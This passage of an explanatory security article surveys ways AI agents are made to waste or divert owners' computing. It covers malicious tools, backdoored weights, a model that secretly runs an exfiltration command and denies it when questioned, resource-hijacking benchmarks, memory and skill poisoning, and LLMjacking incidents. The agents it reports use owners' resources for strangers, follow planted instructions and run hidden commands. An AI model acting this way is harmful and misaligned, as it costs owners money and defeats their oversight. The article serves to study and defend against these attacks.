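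Commercial models with their safety training intact, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also produced working examples of every behaviour. The average cost was 1 to 4 cents per tool. Processor hijacking was one of the harder behaviours for small models. Without the checking step, only 2% of Phi-4's attempts worked.

In the experiments, a tool counted as hijacking the processor if it kept it more than 90% busy for over five seconds, and as hijacking the graphics card if it kept the card's memory and computing capacity each more than 50% occupied for the same time. Nobody checked whether the computation produced anything of value. An attacker could presumably replace it with useful work, such as mining cryptocurrency, but a processor running at 90% is easy to notice.

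*MalTool* tested 130 of the altered real tools by hand, and all of them still performed their normal function while also carrying out the malicious one. These tests covered individual tools and did not measure whether an agent using them would finish its user's task. The malicious code also ran at every call, so the tools had no dormant phase like the one LeechHijack's triggers provide.

Of six code scanners, only Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns in source code, caught most of the standalone processor tools. It missed 8% of them, but 95% of the graphics-card tools. The other five scanners each missed at least 88% of both kinds. When a tool counted as caught if any scanner flagged it, the six together still missed 8% of the processor tools and 85% of the graphics-card tools. For malicious code inside real tools, the combined miss rates were lower, at 5% and 22%.

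The lower rates are less encouraging than they look because Bandit also flagged between 51% and 82% of harmless code repositories, depending on their purpose. An owner who rejected everything it flagged would have to reject most of the tools on offer. *MalTool* notes that malicious code inside a real tool may be easier to catch partly because the scanners would have flagged the real tool anyway.

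*MalTool*'s processor and graphics-card attacks affect the machine that runs the tool, so they do not use the agent owner's hardware if that machine is the tool developer's server. LeechHijack works wherever the tool runs, because it consumes tokens that belong to the agent's owner.

### Backdoors that make a model waste effort

An attacker who can alter a model's training data or weights can backdoor the model itself, without a malicious tool. Several known backdoors of this kind make the model use more computing resources. One is sponge poisoning, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey as interfering with the shortcuts that reduce the computation neural networks need. For example, suitable hardware can skip the many values inside a network that are zero. A poisoned model produces fewer zeros, so the hardware has to do more work. In language models, sponge poisoning makes the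 output longer.

BadThink and BadReasoner apply the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the trigger appears, the model reasons at unnecessary length. The survey classifies all of these attacks as overthinking. It also describes BitHydra, which flips individual bits in a model's stored weights to make it more expensive to run.

These are all amplification attacks. They show that a hidden change to a model can raise its owner's costs, but not that it can make the model do someone else's work.

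### Models that secretly perform a second task

Older research comes closer. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, poisoned the training data of image classifiers so that each classifier could also do a task the attacker chose. They call one of the resulting risks parasitic computing, the name the Notre Dame researchers had given their checksum experiment.

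Suppose a company trains a model to recognise ten kinds of object, and an attacker wants to use it to read handwritten digits. He assigns each digit to a different object, for example zero to "aeroplane". A second neural network disguises his pictures of digits as ordinary photographs while keeping the features that identify each digit. He gets these pictures into the company's training data, labelled with the assigned objects. After training, he submits a disguised zero, receives the answer "aeroplane" and translates it back to zero.

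In this kind of test, the hijacked models did the attacker's task of reading digits with over 99% accuracy. Their accuracy on their original task fell by less than one percentage point when that task was classifying everyday objects, and not at all when it was classifying faces. Hijacking worked less well when the attacker's task was harder, with accuracy of 58.6% for classifying everyday objects and 73.7% for classifying faces.

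*Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models that translate or summarise text. The hijacked model gives a valid translation, but its choice of common words such as articles and prepositions also encodes a classification of the input. The attacker counts these words to find out whether the model classified a film review as positive or negative. The classification was correct for 84.63% of reviews with a translation model and 89.79% with a summarisation model, compared with about half for guessing. The translation model reached 93.30% on a set of news articles classified by topic.

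This work explicitly gives the attacker an economic motive. Using someone else's model avoids hosting costs, which *Get a Model!* cites as 0.11 to 2.44 dollars an hour. *Vera Verto* (2024) later extended the attack to tasks that use a different kind of data from the model's original task, such as text instead of images. It describes the same arrangement, in which the owner pays for maintenance while the attacker uses the model or even offers it to others as his own free service.

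But the attacker in these studies has to submit his own inputs to a public model, rather than take computing from a run the owner has started. The owner would have paid to process a visitor's photograph anyway, and the backdoor changes only what the visitor can learn from the result. The attack also makes little sense for a general-purpose language model, because anyone can ask such a model directly to sort film reviews.

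### Backdoors in an agent's model

A backdoored model running inside an agent can take actions as well as write text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises BadAgent, one of the earliest peer-reviewed demonstrations of this. The researchers poisoned three small open models for tasks involving operating systems, web pages and online shops. For instance, a trigger in the user's request made the agent download a malicious program, and a trigger on a web page made it buy a product the attacker had chosen.

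These attacks succeeded in more than 85% of cases, and the hidden behaviour never appeared without the trigger. Further training on clean data generally failed to remove it. In the main experiments, however, half of the training data for the agent's tasks was malicious, which gave the attacker a great deal of influence.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter open model with a backdoor triggered by the presence of a shell tool. If the tool is available in the first turn of a conversation, the model issues a single command that sends a secret from the machine to the attacker, then answers the user normally. Someone who tries the model in an ordinary chat window sees nothing unusual, because there is no shell. The model issued the command in all 20 trials in which the system prompt prohibited it, and its answers in 10 direct interrogations never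 disclosed this. Training took about three hours on one Apple laptop chip.

This closely resembles covert compute hijacking, since hidden work runs while the user gets a normal answer, but here the hidden work steals data. Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which a poisoned model led the Codex agent to download and run a script. That script also collected secrets, but a script that performed calculations would have arrived the same way.

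*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) shows that editing the weights of only a few neurons can make a model write an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The number of edited neurons limits the length of the command, but a few tokens are enough to start a much larger program, which runs with all the agent's privileges. The paper mentions that owners routinely give agents access to their computing resources, files, and passwords.

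It seems very likely that a weight backdoor could make an agent start an outsider's computation on its host. None of these studies tested this or measured whether the user's task would still finish normally while that computation ran.

Diverting the model's own reasoning would be harder with backdoored weights than with a backdoored tool. A tool can fetch a new question at any time and receive the answer in the next call. Weights stay fixed once the owner has downloaded them, so the attacker would have to choose the questions in advance or train the model to collect them from outside. The model would also need to send its answers somewhere, and any tool call it used for this would be visible to the harness. A tool's developer already has a way to send questions and receive answers, which may be why the only demonstration of stolen reasoning uses a tool.

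The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted such a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research programme on hidden backdoors that the US intelligence community began in 2020. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models when the researchers had clean models for comparison. Reconstructing the trigger from the model was generally more successful but took much more computation. The researchers concluded that the traditional methods are infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. They also consider completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem.

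An owner who downloads a modified open model therefore cannot reliably confirm that it is free of backdoors. Using a commercial model through its developer's own service avoids the risk of a copy altered by a stranger, but the owner must trust the developer and its staff. Using such a service also does not protect against a backdoored tool.

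## How can injected instructions or ordinary-looking requests do the same?

An attacker using LeechHijack has to get an agent's owner to install a malicious tool. A stranger can skip this step by sending the agent a request or placing one where the agent will read it. Many agents will use their owner's access keys to do a stranger's work, even though most refuse to hand the keys over.

In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this agent resource hijacking. The attacker gets an agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker's purposes without handing over the resource itself or its credentials. For example, an agent may refuse to reveal the key to a paid language model but use it to make many calls for the person who asked. It may refuse to give someone access to a graphics card but run that person's training job on it. Zeng and colleagues believe they are the first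 to identify this threat, but LeechHijack appeared a year earlier and also fits their definition.

### ResourceHijackBench

Zeng and colleagues built a test called ResourceHijackBench to measure how often such requests work. It has 900 prompts, with three differently worded prompts for each of 300 scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios from a fixed list of six kinds of resource, with 150 prompts for each kind.

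Two of the six categories are computing resources. "Material" covers graphics cards, processors, memory, storage, bandwidth and machines that build software. "Energy" covers quotas, time and budgets, such as a monthly allowance of model use or a cloud budget. The other four are credentials and permissions, identity and reputation, private information, and channels for reaching other people. Keys to paid services count as credentials, so some attacks in that category probably use computing resources too.

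Each scenario specifies what the resource is normally for, what the attacker wants, and a cover task that makes the request look routine. For example, a project's maintainer might use the organisation's graphics card to test official code, while an outsider asks the agent to use the card to train a personal model. The prompts are split equally among direct requests, implicit requests, and requests that rely on persistent context.

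Each case runs in its own workspace, where local scripts stand in for the graphics card or service and keep a log, so no real resources are involved. The agent receives one message and has five minutes to act. A program then checks the log and the agent's tool calls to see whether the agent used the resource. This is more reliable than reading the agent's reply, because an agent can claim to have finished a job it never started.

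If the program cannot decide a case, GPT-5.5 judges it. GPT-5.5 is also one of the four models tested, and it had the highest attack success rate. A second check covers only cases GPT-5.5 first judged safe, so it can raise the success rate but not lower it. These choices matter more if the program left many cases undecided.

### Results for computing resources

The main experiments used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Attacks on material resources succeeded in 76.9% of cases and attacks on energy in 93.9%. Zeng and colleagues then repeated the test with three other models and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Codex harness.

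| Model and harness | Material | Energy | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 76.9% | 93.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 81.0% | 90.9% | 89.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, OpenClaw | 55.3% | 79.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, OpenClaw | 82.4% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 57.1% | 79.6% | 72.3% |

Attacks on energy succeeded more often than attacks on material resources in every row except Qwen3.8-Max, where the two rates were almost equal. This is possibly because using a quota often takes only an ordinary call to a service, while running a job on a graphics card takes several steps that can go wrong. The boundary between the categories is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's main definition puts graphics cards under material, but the instructions for ResGate, its proposed defence, put them under energy and use material for money and goods.

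The same model was less vulnerable in Codex than in OpenClaw. For material resources, the 95% confidence intervals were 49% to 65% in Codex and 69% to 83% in OpenClaw, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Codex ran without approval prompts and with full access to its machine. An owner who had to approve each command might have stopped some of the attacks.

For comparison, OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro also received 900 routine requests from the resource's rightful owner, each paired with one of the attacks. It completed 85.3% of the requests involving material resources and 93.3% of those involving energy. A stranger trying to use a quota or budget was therefore about as likely to succeed as the owner.

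### Asking for the resource or asking the agent to use it

In a paired test, Zeng and colleagues kept the resource, the attacker's goal, the tools and the environment the same, and changed only the kind of request. One version asked for the resource itself, or for the means to access or control it. The other asked the agent to use the resource for the attacker.

Asking the agent for the resource worked in 3.4% to 7.6% of cases, depending on the model, while asking the agent to use the resource worked in 70.0% to 89.6%. The gap was largest for GPT-5.5, at 5.6% versus 89.6%.

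The contrast was just as clear for computing resources alone. Requests for material resources succeeded in at most 5.4% of cases, and never with GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.8-Max. For energy, the highest rate was 6.1%. The main exception was requests for private information, which succeeded in 12% to 21% of cases.

This result makes sense if the agents judged requests by how suspicious they looked. An owner rarely needs an agent to recite an access key, so a request for one looks suspicious whoever sends it. But owners often ask agents to run jobs, so to refuse an unauthorized job, an agent has to know who is asking and what that person is allowed to request.

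### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user without permission to change these records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. The operating system had checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there.

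An agent is in the same position as the compiler. When it starts a job on a graphics card, the machine checks the permissions of the agent's account, not those of the person who requested the job. The owner gave the agent access for the owner's work, but the permissions don't record that purpose. Zeng and colleagues argue that a proper check would have to cover who set the task, who owns the resource, what the owner allows it to be used for, and who benefits.

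An agent is easier to trick into misusing its permissions than a compiler because it accepts requests in ordinary language. The user in Hardy's example had to give the compiler the name of the billing file, but someone who wants a model trained can describe the job and let the agent find the graphics card.

The benchmark sent each attack prompt to the undefended agent unchanged, as a user's message with no verified identity attached, so the agent could tell a stranger from its owner only by the content of the message. Some of the attacks' success rate therefore reflects missing information rather than bad judgement, and a better model might not do much better with the same information. The test is still realistic for agents that answer anyone who writes to them.

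### Why some attempts failed

An attack can fail without the agent recognising it. Zeng and colleagues classified the failures by cause. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, about half were refusals, requests for confirmation, or other responses to a safety concern. In most of the rest, the agent neither refused nor used the resource. In a small share, it tried to use the resource but failed.

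Most attacks succeeded, so these safety responses stopped only a small share of attempts. Multiplying each model's attack failure rate by the share of those failures due to safety gives about 8% of all attempts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.8-Max.

For Gemini-3.5-Flash, the figure is between 1% and 2%. Attacks on this model succeeded least often, but only 4.8% of the failed attacks involved a safety response. In 83.3%, the model never used the resource. These results are not a good reason to choose Gemini-3.5-Flash for its resistance, since an attacker who explained the job more clearly or asked again might succeed.

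### The Moltbook and Lark cases

Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on two real platforms, using agents they deployed and controlled. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the attacker asked an agent to evaluate a language model on samples he supplied. The agent used its own paid access to a model to run the evaluation and returned the results without revealing the access key.

In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging service, the attacker asked an agent to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). The agent did this on a graphics card available to it, without giving the attacker access to the card.

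These cases show that an agent can use real computing resources to do useful work for an outsider. In both, the attacker wanted the answer or trained model and could request it through the chat, without the hidden return channel that LeechHijack uses. But two chosen examples don't show how often such attacks succeed, and no outside owner was a victim.

### Would the owner notice?

ResourceHijackBench tests whether an agent does an outsider's unauthorised work, which is only one of the two conditions for covert hijacking. It doesn't test whether the owner would notice. An attack counts as successful once the agent has used the resource for the attacker. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent also finished a task for the owner, or on how the owner's bill would change.

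The size of the theft doesn't affect the score either. Because scripts stand in for the resources, using a few cents of a model quota, which might go unnoticed in the monthly bill, counts the same as occupying a graphics card for a week, which would probably delay somebody else's job. The scripts also don't show how good the attacker's results would have been.

An openly worded request leaves a record. In a group chat, the other members can read both the request and the reply. They may see nothing wrong, especially if the agent's job is to help whoever asks, but someone who later wonders about the bill can look up the exchange. People are less likely to notice an instruction hidden in a web page or file, but the agent may ignore it in favor of the user's own request.

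### Instructions that stay in memory

A single message normally gets the attacker one piece of work, but he can get more if the agent saves his instruction and acts on it again later. Many assistants have a memory that keeps facts and preferences about the user from one conversation to the next. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies how an outsider can put false entries into this memory.

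An attacker plants text in a document. When the user asks the assistant to read it, the text leads the assistant to save a false memory, for instance that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. In a later conversation, the memory system retrieves this entry because it seems relevant, and the assistant acts on it as though the user had stated the preference. The document isn't part of that conversation, so checking the conversation's inputs for malicious text would not reveal where the instruction came from.

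Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with 200 goals that required an agent to act. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the false entries, while the other five saved between 67% and 97%. Once an entry was saved, a separate memory manager retrieved it in 94% to 98% of later tasks on a related topic and in 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When an entry was retrieved, the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks.

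The attack succeeds only if all three stages work. The success rate from the document to the final action was between 3% and 66% for related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5% for unrelated ones. An attacker who wants computing time would therefore be more likely to succeed with a false memory about the owner's build jobs than with one about holiday plans.

Few of these goals involved computing resources. Fifty of the 200 were in a category called system hijacking and resource exploitation, which combined ten methods with five settings, such as cloud administration and high-performance computing. One method, adding demanding jobs such as cryptocurrency mining or rendering to a legitimate job queue, accounts for five goals, or 2.5% of the total. Two related methods were changing billing tags so that the victim bears the costs and removing limits on how often a service can be used.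 Most of the other seven methods concerned permissions, network routes or backups.

The success rates above combine all 200 goals, so they are indirect evidence about the five that add jobs to a queue. The agents worked in simulated workspaces, and a language model judged from the logs whether they had acted on the false memory. None of the three rates measures how much computing an action would use.

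False memories can also get into commercial products. Pulipaka and colleagues manually tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of the 25. They chose attacks that had already worked in their own experiments, so the results show that the problem extends beyond their test set-up, but don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

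### From one request to the next

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three places where planted text can survive after an agent finishes a request: the current conversation, the agent's memory, and its skills, which are reusable written instructions for a kind of task. Agents in these experiments could edit their own skills, so text from a web page or tool could become part of the instructions they reused.

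They tested seven models on 1,896 cases, most of them in a simulated two-request format. The agent read the planted text during the first request, and a harmless second request was supposed to trigger it. When the text called for immediate action instead, agents carried out 8.8% of the instructions on average. When the same kind of instruction was meant to take effect at the second request, the rate rose to 27.0% for instructions carried over in the conversation, 32.4% for those in memory and 39.2% for those in skills. A model that resists an instruction when it first appears may still follow it later, when it looks like part of the agent's own notes.

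Planting false facts worked better than planting instructions. If the planted text changed a saved detail, such as a product number, and the user later asked for an action involving that detail, the attack succeeded in 68.9% of cases through the conversation and 58.8% through skills. The agent did what the user asked, but with the wrong target. In principle, a false fact could also redirect computing, for example by changing which account a job is charged to.

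An attack that fails at first can succeed in a new conversation if the agent still has the injected instructions in memory. Li and colleagues started a new session with Qwen3.5-Plus and gave it a second trigger for the instructions it had saved but not yet followed. The share of saved instructions that eventually worked rose from 41.0% to 85.6%.

Six of the seven models still completed everything the user had asked for in more than 60% of runs under attack. In one run, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent first asked the user for the name of a private code repository and a collaborator, added the collaborator to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops. As in a covert hijacking, the agent did unauthorised work alongside the user's task, but here the attacker gained access to data, and the agent's question might have puzzled the user.

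The study has six categories of harm, but none specifically for theft of computing. The closest is economic harm, which covers unauthorised payments, purchases and transfers of resources. In a smaller test in OpenCode, a real coding agent with working file, database and web tools, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time against two models. The tasks used invented data in isolated workspaces. These results support the idea that planted instructions last and can take effect later, but they don't show how much computing an attacker could obtain.

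LeechHijack's tool can fetch new questions, but a saved instruction stays the same unless the attacker can reach the agent again. The attacker could get around this by having the instruction point to an outside source. Ten of the goals in Pulipaka and colleagues' study worked roughly this way, using traditional malware methods such as having the agent download and run a script. Whoever controls the download address can change the script at any time. The researchers found that these goals tended to be harder to plant than most.

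### Skills that keep an agent working

Owners also install skills written by other people, often from public collections. Attackers have an advantage when they put instructions in an installed skill rather than a web page, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack spread over several skills, in which one skill leaves a note for the next.

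Their "Work Loop" attack is the only one of their five that aims at resource use. It works as follows.

1. The agent does part of the user's task under the first skills in the chain.
2. A skill tells it to record that this unit of work is complete and that the next step is to return to the beginning and start another unit.
3. A later skill tells it to read the record and follow the proposed next step.
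4. The agent returns to the first stage and does more work.

The agent wrote the record itself, and the record describes the completed work accurately but falsely claims that more work is needed. Dong and colleagues assume the attacker knows the general topic of the user's task and the files the agent starts with, and can test and revise the skills before publishing them.

The researchers ran the attack on 15 tasks with six models. The token increase in the table is the average of each task's increase over a normal run. The last two columns give the share of the tasks' own checks that the agent's work passed.

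| Model | Token increase | Checks passed normally | Checks passed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.39 times | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.33 times | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.66 times | 57.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.00 times | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.42 times | 46.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.20 times | 69.9% | 56.6% |

Kimi K2.6 used 36 times as many tokens and passed the same number of checks as before, so a user who looked only at the result would have had no reason to be suspicious. With Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5, the quality of the work fell sharply, and many users would have noticed a problem. The averages are sensitive to extreme cases, since one task that used 200 times its normal tokens would add about 13 to the average for 15 tasks.

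The attack's effect depended heavily on how the instructions were divided among skills. With GPT-5.4, putting the whole workflow into one skill reduced the increase from 15.00 times to 1.06 times, and stating the aim openly in a single skill gave 1.10 times. Adding a sixth skill with no new function also reduced the increase, to 4.71 times.

Dong and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a loop raises the cost. Suppose each round costs b tokens and the agent starts another round with probability p. The expected total is then

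b + bp + bp² + … = b / (1 − p)

The expected total is ten times the compute used in one round if p is 0.9, and twenty times if p is 0.95. A limit of H rounds reduces the expected total to b(1 − pᴴ) / (1 − p), which is about 6.5 times the compute used in one round when p is 0.9 and H is ten.

The formula assumes that every round costs the same, but later rounds tend to cost more because the context grows. Dong and colleagues did not estimate p from their experiments, and the model is best used to explain why a small change in the chance of stopping can have a large effect on the bill.

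Work Loop is an amplification attack rather than a covert hijacking. The extra tokens go into more rounds of the user's task, and the attacker gets nothing from them. The same sequence of notes could presumably carry an outsider's question, though the agent would need a way to return the answer. The researchers did not try this.

Another attack in the study, Script Acquisition, may be more useful to a hijacker. Its skills present an outside script as a helper for the task, and the attack succeeds if the agent downloads and runs it. This happened in 75.3% of 174 attempts across the six models. With GPT-5.4, it happened in 75.9% of attempts, while the agent passed 90.0% of the user's checks, compared with 86.8% normally.

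Such a script could do the attacker's computation, but the researchers tested only whether it ran, and they averaged the checks across both successful and failed attacks. As with LeechHijack, it is therefore unclear how often a single run achieved the attacker's goal and also gave the user a good result.

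## What would an attacker gain, and has it happened in practice?

An extra task of the size used in LeechHijack gives an attacker about a cent's worth of model use. A hijacking tool with a thousand regular users would need about 31 years to collect as much as one thief got from stolen access keys in under eight hours. Investigators have documented many cases of stolen keys and exposed models, but there appears to be no confirmed case, outside experiments, of an outsider covertly hijacking a working agent.

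### What is an extra task worth?

The extra tasks that used the most tokens in LeechHijack averaged about 9,000 each. Suppose 1,000 of these are the question, 1,000 are the answer, and 7,000 are the owner's context, which the model has to reread. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, and without caching, the owner pays 1.6 cents for input and 1 cent for output, or 2.6 cents. With Fable 5.1, the same task costs 13 cents.

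The attacker gains less than the owner loses, because the owner also pays for the agent to reread the owner's context, which is of no use to the attacker. Buying the answer directly from Anthropic would cost the attacker 1.2 cents with Sonnet 5.5, for 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

Suppose 1,000 people have installed the tool, each runs an agent with it ten times a day, and every run includes one extra task. In a 30-day month, the attacker gets 300,000 answers. The owners together pay $7,800, and the attacker saves the $3,600 that the answers would have cost.

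Some of the answers are wrong. The four models in LeechHijack answered 63% of the extra questions correctly on average, compared with 85% in their developers' own tests. The attacker therefore gets 189,000 correct answers. To get that many by paying, he would have to ask about 222,000 questions, at a cost of about 2,670 dollars. As a formula, his monthly gain is

G = N × r × c × (a / b)

N is the number of installations, r is the number of extra tasks per installation each month, c is the price of one answer, a is the accuracy of hijacked agents, and b is the accuracy of a model the attacker pays for.

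| Installations | Extra tasks per month | Cost to all owners | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | $780 | $267 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | $7,800 | $2,670 |
| 100,000 | 30 million | $780,000 | $267,000 |

Each owner loses 7.80 dollars a month, and the attacker gains 2.67 dollars per installation. If his users were willing to pay 3 dollars a month for the tool, he would earn more by charging them. The table also leaves out the work of writing a useful tool and persuading people to install it, and the expense of running the server that sends out the questions.

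Bigger tasks would earn an attacker more. A 10,000-token answer from Fable 5.1 is worth 50 cents, but the owner is more likely to notice it on the bill, and Zhang and colleagues expected hijacked agents to do worse on complicated work. Graphics-card time may be a better target. A day-long job on a card that rents for 2 dollars an hour is worth 48 dollars, or as much as 5,400 of the small extra tasks. In the test on Lark, an agent agreed to run a broadly similar job after a request in a group chat.

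### Why a stolen key pays better

Someone with a stolen key can choose the model and send requests of any length until the owner or the provider cuts off access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a case investigated by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. The thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs.

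That is almost $2 per call, which suggests the calls were much longer than a quiz question and its answer. At Fable 5.1 prices, $2 would buy 100,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output.

The thief was supplying keys to Jet Night, a service that resells stolen model access at a discount, so he did not earn a million dollars. Jet Night offers an unlimited plan for about 60 dollars a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs 100 to 250 dollars. Google's researchers also found sellers offering discounts of up to 97% on underground markets, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article. At the largest discount, a million dollars' worth of model use would sell for 30,000 dollars.

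These discounts also make covert hijacking less attractive. A criminal who buys stolen access could get the 2,670 dollars' worth of answers in the example for as little as 80 dollars, without writing a tool or finding a thousand users.

The main advantage of a hijacking tool is that it might last longer than stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, and Google thinks this was probably because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. If a hijacked agent costs its owner less than 8 extra dollars a month, the owner may never look for the cause. The tool's developer also doesn't need to steal any credentials.

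The average price of an AI account on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to a September Google report summarised in ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. If stolen access keeps getting more expensive, criminals will have more reason to look for other ways to use models for free.

### What Google and CrowdStrike found

Google published its main report on LLMjacking on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year. By the time he spoke, some criminals were specialising in breaking into companies' cloud accounts, while others ran services that resold the access.

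Mandiant responded to incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Google saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Attackers most often got in with stolen cloud credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder kept checking the victim's billing page to track the spending.

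In several of these cases, the victim's AI services were switched off until the intruder turned them on with the stolen keys. The intruder wanted the victim's account with the provider, and there may have been no agent to hijack.

Other intruders have set up their own agents inside a victim's cloud. In a case from Google's September report, an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account using a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder installed software for running AI agents, requested a larger GPU quota, and started several large machines at the company's expense.

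Google also suspects a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of running AI models in clouds it had broken into. According to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026), this gave the group free computing power and reduced outside monitoring. Secrecy could make hijacked computing worth more to a spy than its market price, so the calculation above may understate what some attackers would gain.

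CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a theft in May 2026 in more detail. The attacker had a cloud user's long-term access key. The first attempts to use the provider's models failed, partly because the account's owner had never filled in a required form about the intended use. The attacker then gained administrator rights, probably filled in the form, and began sending requests to the models.

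The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, or about 1,600 per second. The provider then limited the rate, and only a small number followed. Most of the requests varied widely in length and used many different models, so CrowdStrike concluded that he was probably passing on requests from paying customers. Many also produced error messages, so he must have received fewer than 200,000 answers. CrowdStrike doesn't say what the victim had to pay.

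CrowdStrike discusses this case under Cost Harvesting, which was the most common of the MITRE ATLAS catalogue's impact techniques in its data. But CrowdStrike defines Cost Harvesting as an attempt to harm the victim financially, and someone reselling access has no obvious wish to do that. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* separates reselling from Cost Harvesting by the attacker's aim. We therefore can't tell from CrowdStrike's ranking how many attackers wanted to cause a large bill and how many didn't care about it.

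### Attackers' agents on other people's models

An attacker can use a model without a key if its owner has left it open to the internet. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and recorded what people sent to it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen keys, or searching for exposed configuration files.

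In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent the honeypot the agent's complete instructions, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. The instructions, which came with about 74 tools, directed the model to find new systems, break into them, steal data and set up cryptocurrency mining. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps, none of which needed human approval.

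The honeypot did not execute any of the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which dates Symantec's report to 21 October. Symantec's evidence therefore shows what the operators wanted to do, but it doesn't identify a victim or show that the agent ever worked as intended.

Two similar cases involved exposed models. On 20 March 2026, somebody sent an exposed model server the full instructions for Strix, a known security-testing agent, and aimed it at a third party's live website. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that the prompt was 140,000 characters long and called for at least 2,000 steps. The cloud-security company Sysdig also found attackers using an exposed model to power an automated attack tool. Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that the attackers were still testing the tool and that Sysdig had not seen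 them use it against another victim.

The Strix prompt shows why someone running an agent would want to use another person's model. At about four characters per token, the prompt contains 35,000 tokens. Sending it 2,000 times uses 70 million input tokens, which would cost $140 at the full Sonnet 5.5 price or about $14 from the cache, not counting the tool results that accumulate.

In all three cases, the attacker used their own agent with someone else's model. In LeechHijack, the attacker uses the owner's agent instead. The owner of an exposed model can find strangers' requests in the server's records, whereas a hijacked agent's requests come from the owner's own software.

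### Are quiet thefts missing from the record?

According to Google, LLMjacking can cause a large jump in charges within hours, while cryptojacking, the secret use of someone's computers to mine cryptocurrency, uses resources gradually. The incidents with known figures fit this description.

But known cases are a poor guide to how common small thefts are, whether they involve stolen keys or hijacked agents. Companies call investigators when they notice something, and a $100,000 bill is hard to overlook. Morin says that an attacker who doesn't use an extremely large number of tokens "might fly under the radar". Google's researchers found one group testing stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A thief who never made larger requests might not appear in any report.

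### Chatbots that write code for strangers

Google mentions that outsiders have persuaded companies' customer-support chatbots to do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code. It calls this "low-level resource theft" and contrasts it with LLMjacking, where criminals bypass the chatbot and access the model behind it directly.

Of the known cases, this one is closest to the requests in ResourceHijackBench. Generating a 2,000-token program with Sonnet 5.5 costs the company about 2 cents, plus the cost of processing the request and the chatbot's instructions.

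It is still not a covert hijacking as defined here. The stranger is the chatbot's user at the time, so the chatbot has no separate task to complete for its owner. His request and the code are both in the chat record, although a company may not read it. Google's remark, as quoted by Help Net Security, also does not include a count, a named company or a cost.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

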